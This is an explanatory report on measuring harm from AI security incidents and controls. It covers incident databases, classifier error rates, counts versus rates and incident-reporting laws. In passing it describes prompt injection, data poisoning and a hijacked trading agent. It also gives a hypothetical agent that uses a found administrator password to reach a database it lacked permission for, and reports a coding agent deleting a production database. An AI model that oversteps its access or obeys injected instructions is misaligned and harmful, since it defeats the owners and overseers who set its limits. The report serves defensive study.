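# Measuring how AI security incidents and controls affect real-world harm

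## What is an AI security incident, and what counts as harm?

An AI security incident is an event in which someone attacks an AI system or uses one to attack something else, or in which an AI system gains unauthorised access. Only some of these incidents cause harm, such as the loss of money, private data, health or a service people depend on. Companies and governments try to prevent, detect or limit incidents with security controls such as filters, permission limits and monitoring. These controls also have drawbacks. For example, a filter that stops a poisoner from finding out what dose of a drug is dangerous may also stop a nurse who needs the same information.

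Measuring how AI security incidents and controls affect harm requires terms from computer security, product safety and statistics. These fields define several of the same words differently, especially "incident". When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, it still listed definitions and taxonomy among the topics to explore.

### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and agents that overstep

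Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides for that workshop, separate incidents in which AI is the object from those in which it is the subject. The first group includes attacks on AI systems. An attacker may hide instructions in an email or web page that the system will read (prompt injection), tamper with its training data (data poisoning), or steal the model. In the second group, attackers use AI against another target. Raunak and Cihon give the example of a state actor that runs offensive cyber operations through several accounts with one AI provider.

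Some incidents have no attacker. Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a system that can use software tools as well as answer questions, to finish a sales report. The agent lacks permission to open a database it needs, finds an administrator's password in an old file, and uses it. Raunak and Cihon have no separate class for this. They would probably class it as a malfunction, alongside "specification gaming", where a system meets the letter of its goal in a way nobody wanted. But there is good reason to treat it as a security matter, because an access boundary failed and the staff who discover it must investigate as they would after a human intrusion. They need to find out which credentials the agent used, which data it reached and whether it still has access.

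Misuse is harder to distinguish from a security incident. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) counts an event as a security incident if a hosted model serves a request it was not supposed to serve. McGregor directs the organisation behind the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI harms. Developers can use his test to decide which events to investigate as failures of their own defences. However, a developer that forbids more uses will record more security incidents, even if people use the model in the same way. Counting every use of AI in an attack, whether or not the developer forbade it, avoids this problem.

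### Security incidents and accidents

Most security incidents differ from accidents because an attacker is involved. *Safety and security are not the same*, a blog post on the website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), includes an example of each in which a machine misread an image. The post gives its authors' views, not the organisation's. In the accident, a British traffic camera mistook the text on a pedestrian's shirt for a number plate, and officials fined an unrelated person. In the attack, fraudsters in China allegedly used face-swapping software to get past a facial recognition check and steal money.

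Two more of the post's examples similarly contrast an accident with alleged malice. Amazon's voice assistant Alexa recommended a dangerous TikTok challenge to a ten-year-old, while Google's image search returned antisemitic pictures for "Jewish baby strollers", allegedly because of a hate campaign. Whether an incident involves malice does not indicate how bad the outcome is. The most serious allegation in the post, that a chatbot influenced a teenager toward suicide, concerns an accident.

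Attackers change how incidents recur. The OECD post gives the example of people who alter their faces so that a home security camera no longer detects them. How often this happens again depends on how easy the trick is, how many people know it and how many other products contain the same parts. Publishing the details helps both owners and burglars. Because attackers respond to what defenders do, last year's rate is a less reliable guide to future attacks than to future accidents.

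Policy work often separates security incidents from safety and rights incidents. For instance, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) covers safety and rights incidents but excludes compromises by outsiders, though it acknowledges that the two can be related.

The post also asserts that not all harm events are security incidents, which is plainly right, and that all security incidents are harm events, which is open to dispute. Raunak and Cihon take their working definition of an attack on AI from a US government playbook. It covers any occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information, so an occurrence can qualify before it causes any loss. For example, a thief who copies an encrypted file but never manages to open it has caused a security incident and perhaps no harm.

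A defender of the claim could argue that the intrusion is itself the harm. This is plausible when the stolen file is a medical record, because the patient has lost privacy whether or not the thief uses it. It is much less convincing for the encrypted file. And if every compromise counts as harm by definition, we can't ask how much harm compromises cause.

Definitions of "incident" differ in the same way. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, reserves the term for events that lead, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026), the AI Incident Database also accepts alleged harms and near-harms. Suppose an attacker hijacks an agent and orders it to send money abroad, but the bank cancels the payment in time. This would be a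 hazard under the OECD paper's definition and an incident under the database's. A security team would open an incident file before knowing whether any money was lost. The security team's usage is the most convenient for measurement, because it leaves the harm to be established separately.

### From weakness to harm

A weakness in an AI system, such as an agent's inability to tell its owner's instructions from a stranger's, causes harm only after several steps. Someone first finds an exploit, a method of taking advantage of the weakness. The exploit leads to a compromise, in which the attacker controls or can read something that should have been out of reach. The compromise has a consequence, such as a payment, a deletion or a leak. Harm is the loss that people, organisations, property or the environment then suffer.

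One case in the OECD post includes every step in the chain from compromise to harm. Someone allegedly entered fraudulent prompts through the dashboard of AIXBT, a purported AI trading agent, and the agent transferred 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency, out of a wallet. The dashboard access was the compromise, the transfer was the consequence, and the owner's financial loss was the harm. When an agent oversteps without an attacker, its own action replaces the exploit, and the rest of the chain is the same.

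The size of a compromise is a poor measure of the harm it causes. In a hypothetical case, an attacker tricks a retailer's chatbot into releasing four million records, all of them product reviews already public on the retailer's site. The company's engineers spend a weekend responding. Another attacker uses the same trick on a clinic's scheduling assistant to change one record, the date of a patient's dialysis. The patient misses the session and ends up in intensive care. A count of stolen or altered records would score the first incident four million times higher than the second.

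The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed cases from the AI Incident Database and concluded that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with model capabilities. Many of the harmful systems performed a single task. The review covers AI harms in general, including accidents, so its findings apply only loosely to attacks.

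A rough sum shows where the links matter:

expected harm = attempts × share that compromise the system × share of compromises with a consequence × average loss per consequence

Most security tests measure the second term. A control that halves this term halves the harm only if the other three terms stay the same, but attackers may respond by trying twice as often.

### Kinds of harm

Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, based the CSET taxonomy on a year of classifying about 100 incidents. They divide harm into tangible harm, which a third party can observe and verify, and intangible harm, which usually cannot be observed directly even when its effects are visible. They suggest five categories of each and allow for others.

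| Tangible harm | Intangible harm |
|---|---|
| Harm to physical health or safety | Detrimental content, such as misinformation or hate speech |
| Financial loss | Bias and differential treatment |
| Damage to property | Violation of human or civil rights |
| Damage to infrastructure | Harm to democratic norms |
| Damage to the environment | Infringement of privacy |

The taxonomy separates tangible from intangible harm because people agree more about tangible harms, such as a broken arm. Hoffmann and Frase describe a Scottish football club whose AI camera failed to broadcast a match because it kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball. Some would call that an inconvenience and others emotional distress to the fans or the referee. This disagreement is a problem for security because a typical result of a breach, the exposure of private data, counts as intangible harm. CSET's version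 of the taxonomy for the AI Incident Database tracks only three kinds of intangible harm (detrimental content, differential treatment, and harm to rights or democratic norms) and has no category for privacy.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to rate the database's incidents, takes ten harm categories from CSET and adds psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

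### Hazards, near misses, severity and exposure

A hazard is a circumstance that could lead to harm. A near miss is an event that almost caused harm, and Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards. Hoffmann and Frase illustrate the difference with a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car hits a pedestrian, harm has occurred. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss. If the junction is empty, no harm is imminent, but the fault is still a hazard, which they call a "harm issue".

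By their test, an event is a near miss if only randomness, luck or an atypical intervention prevented the harm. Applied to security, the test sensibly excludes attacks that a filter routinely stops and includes those that an engineer notices by chance.

Severity is how bad a harm is on a stated scale. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives whoever reports an event five levels to choose from: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. Under the OECD's definitions, a serious incident involves, for example, a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a disaster disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. This scale combines whether harm happened with how much, so a hazard that could have killed thousands ranks below an incident that cost someone fifty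 dollars. Laws set their own thresholds for the incidents that companies must report.

The MIT tracker rates each category of harm separately, on five levels from negligible to catastrophic, which avoids mixing them. But "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so an incident that caused a trivial injury gets the same score as one whose news coverage never mentions injuries. Both scales are rankings with no fixed distance between levels, so an average of their scores means very little. Financial losses and the numbers of deaths, injuries and people affected would be better to work with. Perset and colleagues include an optional field for these figures, but make severity and type of harm mandatory.

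Exposure is the amount of use, or the number of users or systems, in which an incident could have occurred. Dividing the number of incidents by exposure gives a rate. McGregor borrows the idea from road safety, where the useful measure is crashes per mile travelled. If reported attacks on AI agents double in a year while the number of tasks that people give to agents triples, the count rises by 100% but the rate per task falls by a third, so the same data could support opposite headlines.

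### What a control can get right and wrong

Many security controls sort requests into those to stop and those to let through. A classifier often does this sorting. It is a model that screens requests or answers and flags the ones it classifies as dangerous. Each decision has one of four outcomes. The figures below are invented. They are based on a million requests, 100 of which are attacks, and a classifier that catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other requests.

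| | Control stops it | Control lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Correct block: 90 | Missed attack: 10 |
| Harmless request | False block: 9,999 | Correct pass: 989,901 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the control wrongly flags, here 9,999 out of 999,900, or 1%. It is easily confused with the share of flags that are wrong, which is over 99% in this example. Attacks are so rare that even a small error rate on harmless requests produces far more false flags than correct ones. A developer can make false flags less disruptive with a fallback, which sends flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them.

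Attack success rate is the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. It can be lower than the share the classifier misses, because the model behind the classifier may still refuse. If the 100 attacks in the table came from a test team, and the model refused four of the ten that the classifier missed, the attack success rate would be 6%.

A system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so that rate needs to be reported alongside measures of how much useful work the system does. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks that a system completes when nobody is attacking it. If an agent completes 80 of 100 office tasks without a control and 72 with it, the control has reduced benign utility from 80% to 72%. Utility under attack is the share of ordinary tasks completed during an attack. It can reveal a failure that the other two measures can miss, in which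 an agent resists the attack but abandons the user's task.

### What would have happened otherwise

All of these figures describe what a system did. To say that an incident caused harm or that a control prevented it, we also need the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the incident or control. Hoffmann and Frase's definition of AI harm requires that the harm would not have occurred if the AI system had not been involved or had behaved differently. They exclude a driverless metro train that hit a wall in Delhi in 2017, because staff had failed to set the brakes after a maintenance check, but include the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, because its model struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians.

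It is harder to tell whether harm would have happened without AI in attacks than in crashes. A scammer who uses a chatbot to write to a pensioner might have stolen the same savings with a letter he wrote himself, in which case the loss is real but the AI caused none of it. The effect of controls is also hard to judge, because an attacker blocked by one company's filter may get what he wants from another company's model an hour later.

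Because counterfactuals are hard to observe, researchers usually rely on a surrogate, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the harm they care about. Doctors do this when they judge a drug by its effect on blood pressure instead of waiting to see whether patients have strokes. Attack success rate and false positive rate are both surrogates. The false positive rate, for example, counts wrongly flagged requests but doesn't measure what happened to the people who made them. A surrogate is useful to the extent that it changes with the actual harm, and only evidence from outside the test can show that it does.

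Two empirical questions remain. How much harm do AI security incidents cause beyond what would have happened anyway? How much harm do the controls against them prevent, and how much do the controls themselves cause?

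## What do public incident databases record, and can their counts become rates?

Public incident databases are the best-known record of harm from AI. Most of them collect news stories, and people often read their yearly totals as a measure of danger. To turn a total into a rate, researchers also need to know how much people used AI and what share of incidents reached the database. They can roughly estimate both for some accidents, but there is usually too little public data to do so for attacks.

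### How an incident becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, who submit links to articles about AI systems that hurt or nearly hurt people. Human editors then decide whether each event fits the database's definition and group all the reports about it under one incident number. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) report in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the database had received 5,866 submissions and held 1,460 incidents by mid-2026. Only 123 named contributors made 4,932 of those submissions, and most contributors just pass on articles they come across.

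Each entry has a title, a description, a date, the alleged deployer, the system involved and the parties harmed or nearly harmed. Krawczyk and colleagues point out that these core fields are reliably filled, but that the type of harm is recorded in optional taxonomies, which annotators apply inconsistently. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, and only 214 had labels from CSET's harm taxonomy. An older severity field in the AI Incident Database also mixes outcomes with near misses. Its "severe" level covers both events that gravely injured or killed a few people and events that almost did.

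The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software instead of volunteers. A news intelligence platform supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models sort the clusters into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. Entries include the type of harm, its severity, the place and the groups affected. Language models also identify those groups, although *AI Harmonics* (2025), a proposal for ranking AI harms, favors having experts do this.

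The monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards by mid-2026, about ten times as many entries as the AI Incident Database. Some of the difference comes from wider coverage and some from duplicates. The software processes articles in four-day windows, so a follow-up story a week later can become a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three separate cases remained.

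The newest of these collections, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), covers only AI agents and similar systems. Its curators searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, for events disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. They found 602 candidates, which became 487 records after they merged duplicates. Every record must have a source that the curators could open and an exact quotation that establishes the event.

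The registry has a separate field for whether a real party suffered a real consequence. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database, which the registry counts as realised harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The registry counts this as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

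| How the event came to light | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability found and responsibly disclosed | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve realised harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that this share reflects the mix of sources, not the risk of using an agent. If researchers had published twice as many disclosures and demonstrations, with the same proportion causing harm, the share would fall to about 24% even though agents were no safer. One website supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, and none of those 75 involved realised harm. Excluding that website raises the share with realised harm in this group from 24% to 31%.

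### Severity ratings by a language model

MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database and adds the classifications that most entries lack. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* gives the current total as 1,600 incidents. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how a language model classifies incidents in two steps. The model first reads the news reports, summarises the incident and lists the harms. In a second request, it rates the severity of each harm using only that list. Mylius withheld the articles from this second step because their commentary had contributed to wrong ratings.

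The ratings cover the ten kinds of harm that Hoffmann and Frase suggest, five tangible and five intangible. MIT's website now lists 13 categories, but *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses the export of 10 June 2026, which contains only those ten.

Each harm in that export has a direct, an indirect and an inferred rating. Suppose a fraudster clones a woman's voice and persuades her father to send him $9,000. The $9,000 is a direct financial harm. If the father then misses his rent and is charged a penalty, the penalty is an indirect one. If the article mentions that neighbours received similar calls, the model's inferred rating may cover further losses that nobody reported. Ten harms with three ratings each give every incident 30 scores. The official scale runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), but the export also contains zeros,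 which Giudici and colleagues treat as no recorded harm in their main analysis.

Most of the scores are at the bottom of the scale. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents score 1 and only ten score 5. A 1 also covers incidents with no reported loss, so the scores don't show how many of those 1,166 cost anyone money.

The inferred ratings particularly affect the ranking of financial harm. Giudici and colleagues calculate an index that rises as more incidents score high on the scale. Financial harm ranks fourth of the ten harms on direct ratings and first on inferred ones. Much of the financial harm in the tracker therefore depends on what the model concluded from the articles. This complicates security research because most fraudsters are after money.

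Statistics built on these scores can also mislead. Giudici and colleagues rank the ten harms by how concentrated their ratings are, and suggest that the most concentrated may deserve a closer look. Environmental harm ranks first, with 0.461 on one of their measures, because the database contains hardly any of it. Nearly all its ratings are at the lowest level, and the formula gives 0.462 when every incident has the same rating. Giudici and colleagues do caution that a high value doesn't mean severe or common harm.

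In 2025 Mylius estimated from spot checks that the model's severity rating was one or two points away from a human's for about 20% of incidents. Two points on the five-point scale is the difference between "negligible" and the middle rating. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents, then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels. Eight language models rated the same incidents.

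MIT measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, with large disagreements counting more than small ones. The two human reviewers' agreement on severity was 0.31, which is conventionally rated "fair". Several models agreed with the final labels at least as well as the reviewers agreed with each other. MIT's conclusion that models can approach the reliability of expert reviewers holds for this sample, but the reviewers weren't very reliable.

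The sample contained one incident from the privacy and security domain and two involving malicious actors, so it provides almost no evidence about how well the models rate security incidents. The reviewers, like the models, could use only the news reports, so agreement between them shows that they read the reports similarly but not that the reports described the harm correctly. MIT calls the study a pilot and plans a larger one.

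### What the records leave out about security

The core fields of the AI Incident Database don't cover what a security team wants to know after a breach: which weakness the attacker exploited, what access they gained, which controls were running and why they failed. An optional taxonomy of goals, methods and failures covers technical causes, but in 2024 only 188 incidents had labels from it. Even the name of the AI system is often missing. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Booth (2026) reported for TIME that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that coverage of a scam names the platform where it circulated but not the tool that made it.

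The Agent Incident Registry has fields for how the attacker got in, which guardrails were in place, whether the attacker bypassed them and what the company fixed afterwards, but public sources seldom supply enough information to fill them. Kumar and colleagues left the performance of controls, the agents' tool privileges and the size of financial losses out of their analysis because too few sources reported them. Better forms alone won't fill these gaps, because the companies that have the information haven't published it.

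Incomplete records of controls can lead to false conclusions. In the registry, realised harm appears in 8% of records about agents that need human approval and 54% of records about fully autonomous ones. Human approval may well reduce harm, but these figures can't establish that, because the two groups contain different kinds of records. The approval group contains just one attack in the wild and one accidental failure. The rest are disclosures and demonstrations, which rarely cause harm with or without human approval. The fully autonomous group contains 33 real-world attacks and failures.

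Vulnerability catalogues, by contrast, record more about weaknesses than about their victims. Krawczyk and colleagues found 40 vulnerabilities in the public listings of the AI Vulnerability Database, a volunteer project, but only ten reports of specific cases. ATLAS, a knowledge base from the US non-profit MITRE, describes techniques that attackers use against AI systems. One study cited by Krawczyk and colleagues found 89 real-world attack scenarios in ATLAS and the AI Incident Database combined.

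MITRE also runs an AI incident sharing scheme, through which organisations exchange anonymised accounts of attacks on their AI systems. A closed exchange can collect details that a company wouldn't give a journalist, but outsiders can't count the incidents in it. Reports that companies must file with regulators could fill some of the same gaps, though regulators have no general duty to publish them.

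Merging the two types of record produces an uneven collection. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) tests a well-known ranking of security risks against 6,639 incidents, which three language models classified independently. Only 342 of the incidents come from AIAAIC, a collection of news reports on AI harms. The study warns that its counts for categories of harm are based on weaker measurement than those for categories of security weakness.

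### The counts, and the share that concerns security

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* gives the same figures and shows that the yearly count stayed under 100 until 2022. The database's editors keep adding incidents from past years, so its totals change after publication. Monthly incidents in the OECD's monitor peaked at 435 in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326.

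The share of incidents that concern security depends on how security is defined. In the MIT export, 112 of the 1,498 incidents (7%) belong to the "privacy and security" domain. Another 567 (38%) belong to "malicious actors", and the vast majority of those are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, according to MIT. If only attacks on AI systems count, the share is 7% or less, because the privacy and security domain also includes privacy failures with no attacker. It could be as high as 45% if every use of AI against a victim counts. Incidents in which agents exceed their authority might be in either domain or among the 314 system failures, and can't be identified from the domain labels.

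Growth also varies by type of incident. Booth found that reports of malicious actors rose eightfold between 2022 and 2025, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. An overall figure such as "AI incidents rose 55%" doesn't show that reports of scams surged while reports of some other incidents fell.

An entry is also a poor unit of harm, because it can cover one person or thousands. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against many families. Editors can record this as one incident or as one per family, and either choice is defensible. Mengesha and colleagues had the same problem when they searched for harmful chatbot conversations. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025. A language model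 estimated that the 12 entries described between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, almost all of them from two entries. One covered an OpenAI statement on how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other covered an assessment of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. The number of entries rose sixfold from 2024 to 2025, while the estimated number of cases rose more than five-thousandfold.

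### Which incidents go missing

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass through before a database counts it. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

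An incident must pass through every filter to be recorded, so the losses compound. In a hypothetical case with six filters, raising the share of incidents that each one lets through from 70% to 80% would raise the share that reaches the database from about 12% to about 26%. The recorded count would more than double even if the number of real incidents stayed the same.

The filters also make harm to some victims more likely to be recorded than harm to others. When a chatbot produces something shocking in English in front of an American with a large social media following, the incident is very likely to become an entry. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single applicant can see the pattern or afford to sue, and the lender may replace the model before anyone notices.

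Security incidents are especially likely to be lost at two of the filters. The victim of a phishing email usually can't tell whether a person or a language model wrote it, so the attack may be recorded as ordinary fraud. And a company that has lost customer data through its AI agent has a strong incentive to disclose only what the law requires. Failed attacks leave even less trace. By contrast, researchers who find flaws in well-known products want the credit, which helps explain why disclosures and demonstrations make up 59% of the Agent Incident Registry.

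The filters distort trends mainly if they change from year to year, which they probably do. Atherton told Booth that the growth in recorded incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. Journalists who spend more time on AI find more incidents, and readers who have heard of deepfake scams recognise them sooner.

A standard way to estimate missing cases is to compare two lists, as ecologists do for fish and epidemiologists do for disease. Suppose one database has 300 incidents, another has 200, and 100 are on both. The first database has half of the incidents in the second, so perhaps it has half of all incidents, which would make 600 in total. This method requires the two lists to be independent, but the AI databases draw largely on the same news. They tend to share the incidents that make headlines and miss the ones no journalist hears about, so the estimate would be too low. Kumar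 and colleagues similarly note that duplicate reports in their own registry can't be used to determine how many events nobody disclosed.

### From a count to a rate

The number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × true rate × probability of being recorded

The true rate is the number of incidents per unit of exposure, including incidents nobody recorded. From 2024 to 2025, the left side of the equation rose by 55%. Each row in the table below is consistent with that rise, but the changes in use and recording are invented.

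| Use of AI | Probability of being recorded | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Up 55% |
| Doubled | Unchanged | Down 22% |
| Doubled | Up by half | Down 48% |
| Doubled | Down by half | Up 55% |

The second row is 362 divided by 233, or 1.55, divided again by two, which gives 0.78, a fall of 22%. Anyone who claims that AI became more or less dangerous per use in 2025 is implicitly assuming that one of these rows is correct.

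Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for making that choice openly. It begins with a precise question that follows their SORT framework, naming a Subject, an Opportunity for harm, a Risk event and a Timeframe. For example, among German companies that let an AI agent read incoming email, how many lost money to a prompt injection in 2026? The companies are the subject, the agent's access to email is the opportunity, the loss is the risk event, and 2026 is the timeframe. The subject and the opportunity define the exposure, so the analyst can't divide by all companies or all users of AI without saying so.

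Next the analyst estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. The best source is an authoritative register. If there isn't one, the analyst combines partial sources or, if that isn't possible, asks experts for a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate. Incident databases mainly provide a minimum, since the true harm can't be smaller than what they have recorded.

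The method assigns one of five labels. "Escalating" means that harm per use is growing while exposure grows or holds steady. "Mitigating" means that exposure is growing but harm per use is not, "concentrating" means that exposure is falling but harm per use is not, and "receding" means that neither is growing. Everything else is "unclassifiable". Because the method compares two periods, a constant bias cancels out. If a database records one in fifty incidents in both years, the ratio of the two years' counts is still correct.

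Mengesha and colleagues applied this to Americans who confide suicidal thoughts to a chatbot. They estimated the number of US users from figures on ChatGPT's audience and market share. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Combining these figures gave roughly 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They derived the share of undesired responses from test results OpenAI had published. That share fell from about 60% to 20% in August 2025 and to 8% in October. Multiplying the number of conversations by the share of undesired responses gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

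The number of harmful conversations therefore rose by about two thirds, while the share of at-risk conversations that went badly fell from 60% to 33%. Mengesha and colleagues label this "mitigating" and stress that total harm can still grow under that label. They also simulated how errors in the inputs might change the result, using their own rough estimates of how large those errors could be. The result was "mitigating" in 59% of simulations, unclear in 32%, and "escalating" in 10%.

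The calculation separates two trends that a raw count would have merged. But the improvement in the rate comes entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models, which the study applies to every other company's chatbots. Companion apps popular with teenagers may have improved less or not at all. The study also counts bad replies as harm, using them as a surrogate for injury, and doesn't estimate how many people hurt themselves because of them.

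That example concerns accidents. When Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, both were unclassifiable. The method assumes that exposure grows with ordinary use, for which companies sometimes publish figures. But the number of people who use AI is a poor guide to how often criminals try to exploit it. Attackers don't publish figures on their attempts, and failed attempts go unreported.

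Mengesha and colleagues could classify voice-clone fraud only by using a broad population as the exposure instead of the people fraudsters targeted, which they call a weak denominator. If fraudsters make three times as many calls and the same share succeed, harm per resident triples while harm per call stays the same. A bank needs the number of calls to tell whether its customers have become easier to fool.

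AI companies can better supply such figures. They can count the tasks their agents performed, the documents with hidden instructions that their filters caught, and the accounts they closed for attempted attacks. These counts would miss attacks that nobody noticed, but even a rough count of attempts would be more useful than the number of users.

### Surveys, complaints and insurance claims

A survey of organisations has a known denominator, the number that answered. Stanford's AI Index and the consulting firm McKinsey asked business leaders in 2024 and 2025 whether their organisation had experienced an AI incident. In both years, 8% said yes. But among the organisations that had experienced incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%, and the share that rated their own response as excellent fell from 28% to 18%.

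If the survey is right, incidents became more frequent in the organisations that had them but no more widespread, a distinction the database count can't show. The evidence is weak, though, because the changes in frequency are based on the answers of fewer than one in ten respondents, and the survey left out China. Stanford HAI also used the OECD's broad definition of an incident, which includes rights violations and accidents, so the 8% isn't a rate of security incidents. Business leaders can't report a breach that nobody in the company has discovered, and they may not know about harm to people outside it, such as a family that loses its savings to a deepfake scammer.

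Complaints to the police can capture AI-enabled fraud, such as scams that use cloned voices. The FBI collects reports of internet crime and publishes yearly totals with the losses that victims state, which news-based databases usually lack. But many victims never complain, because they are embarrassed or don't expect to get their money back. Those who do complain can report the use of AI only if they noticed it, and a good voice clone is hard to notice. The number of AI-related complaints therefore depends on victims' awareness as well as on the amount of crime. A campaign that teaches pensioners to recognise cloned voices could raise that number while reducing losses.

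Insurance claims give better figures for the size of a loss, because the insurer checks the amount before paying. Insurers also know how many policies they have sold, so they can calculate a claim rate for their own customers. Claims leave out people and companies without cover, losses below the deductible, and harms that no policy pays for, such as most of the distress that follows a leak of intimate photographs. An adjuster who handles a claim for a fraudulent bank transfer may also have no reason to record whether the caller's voice was synthetic.

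Multiplying the frequency of incidents from a survey by the average insurance claim would overestimate losses, because the survey counts small incidents that never lead to a claim and so aren't included in that average. A survey that asked each organisation for the cost of its most recent incident, even if that was zero, would avoid this mismatch.

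## Which incidents must companies report to authorities?

Companies have information about their own AI incidents that journalists can't get, and a few governments now require them to report some of it. As of December 2026, the requirements in force apply only to developers of the most capable models. Under most of the legal criteria, an incident is reportable only if someone has already suffered serious harm, so many break-ins and escapes don't qualify.

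### Which duties already apply

The EU's AI Act requires two groups of AI providers to report serious incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps run a power grid. Their providers must report to a regulator in the country where the incident happened. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Their providers must report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for these models.

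Article 73 has no practical effect yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. The duty to assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights also starts in December 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). On 26 September 2025 the Commission opened a consultation on draft guidance for Article 73, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (Freshfields, 2025). The interpretations of Article 73 below come from that draft, and a final version could change them.

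Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains. Companies can show compliance by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes a form, published in November 2025, for reporting the information listed in the Code.

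California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers of frontier models (the most advanced ones) to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that these two laws and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically.

| Law | Applies from | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Are individual reports published? |
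|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems, to a national regulator | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure | No general duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the Code of Practice | August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the AI Office | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | No general duty to publish |
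| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No, but the state must publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large frontier developers, to the state | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | No general duty to publish |

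New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is stricter than the EU's for most incidents, but the EU gives providers only two days when an incident disrupts critical infrastructure. Foxxe Labs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark* therefore overstates the difference when it calls New York's deadline more demanding than anything in Europe.

### Causation, and harm that has not happened yet

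The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025).

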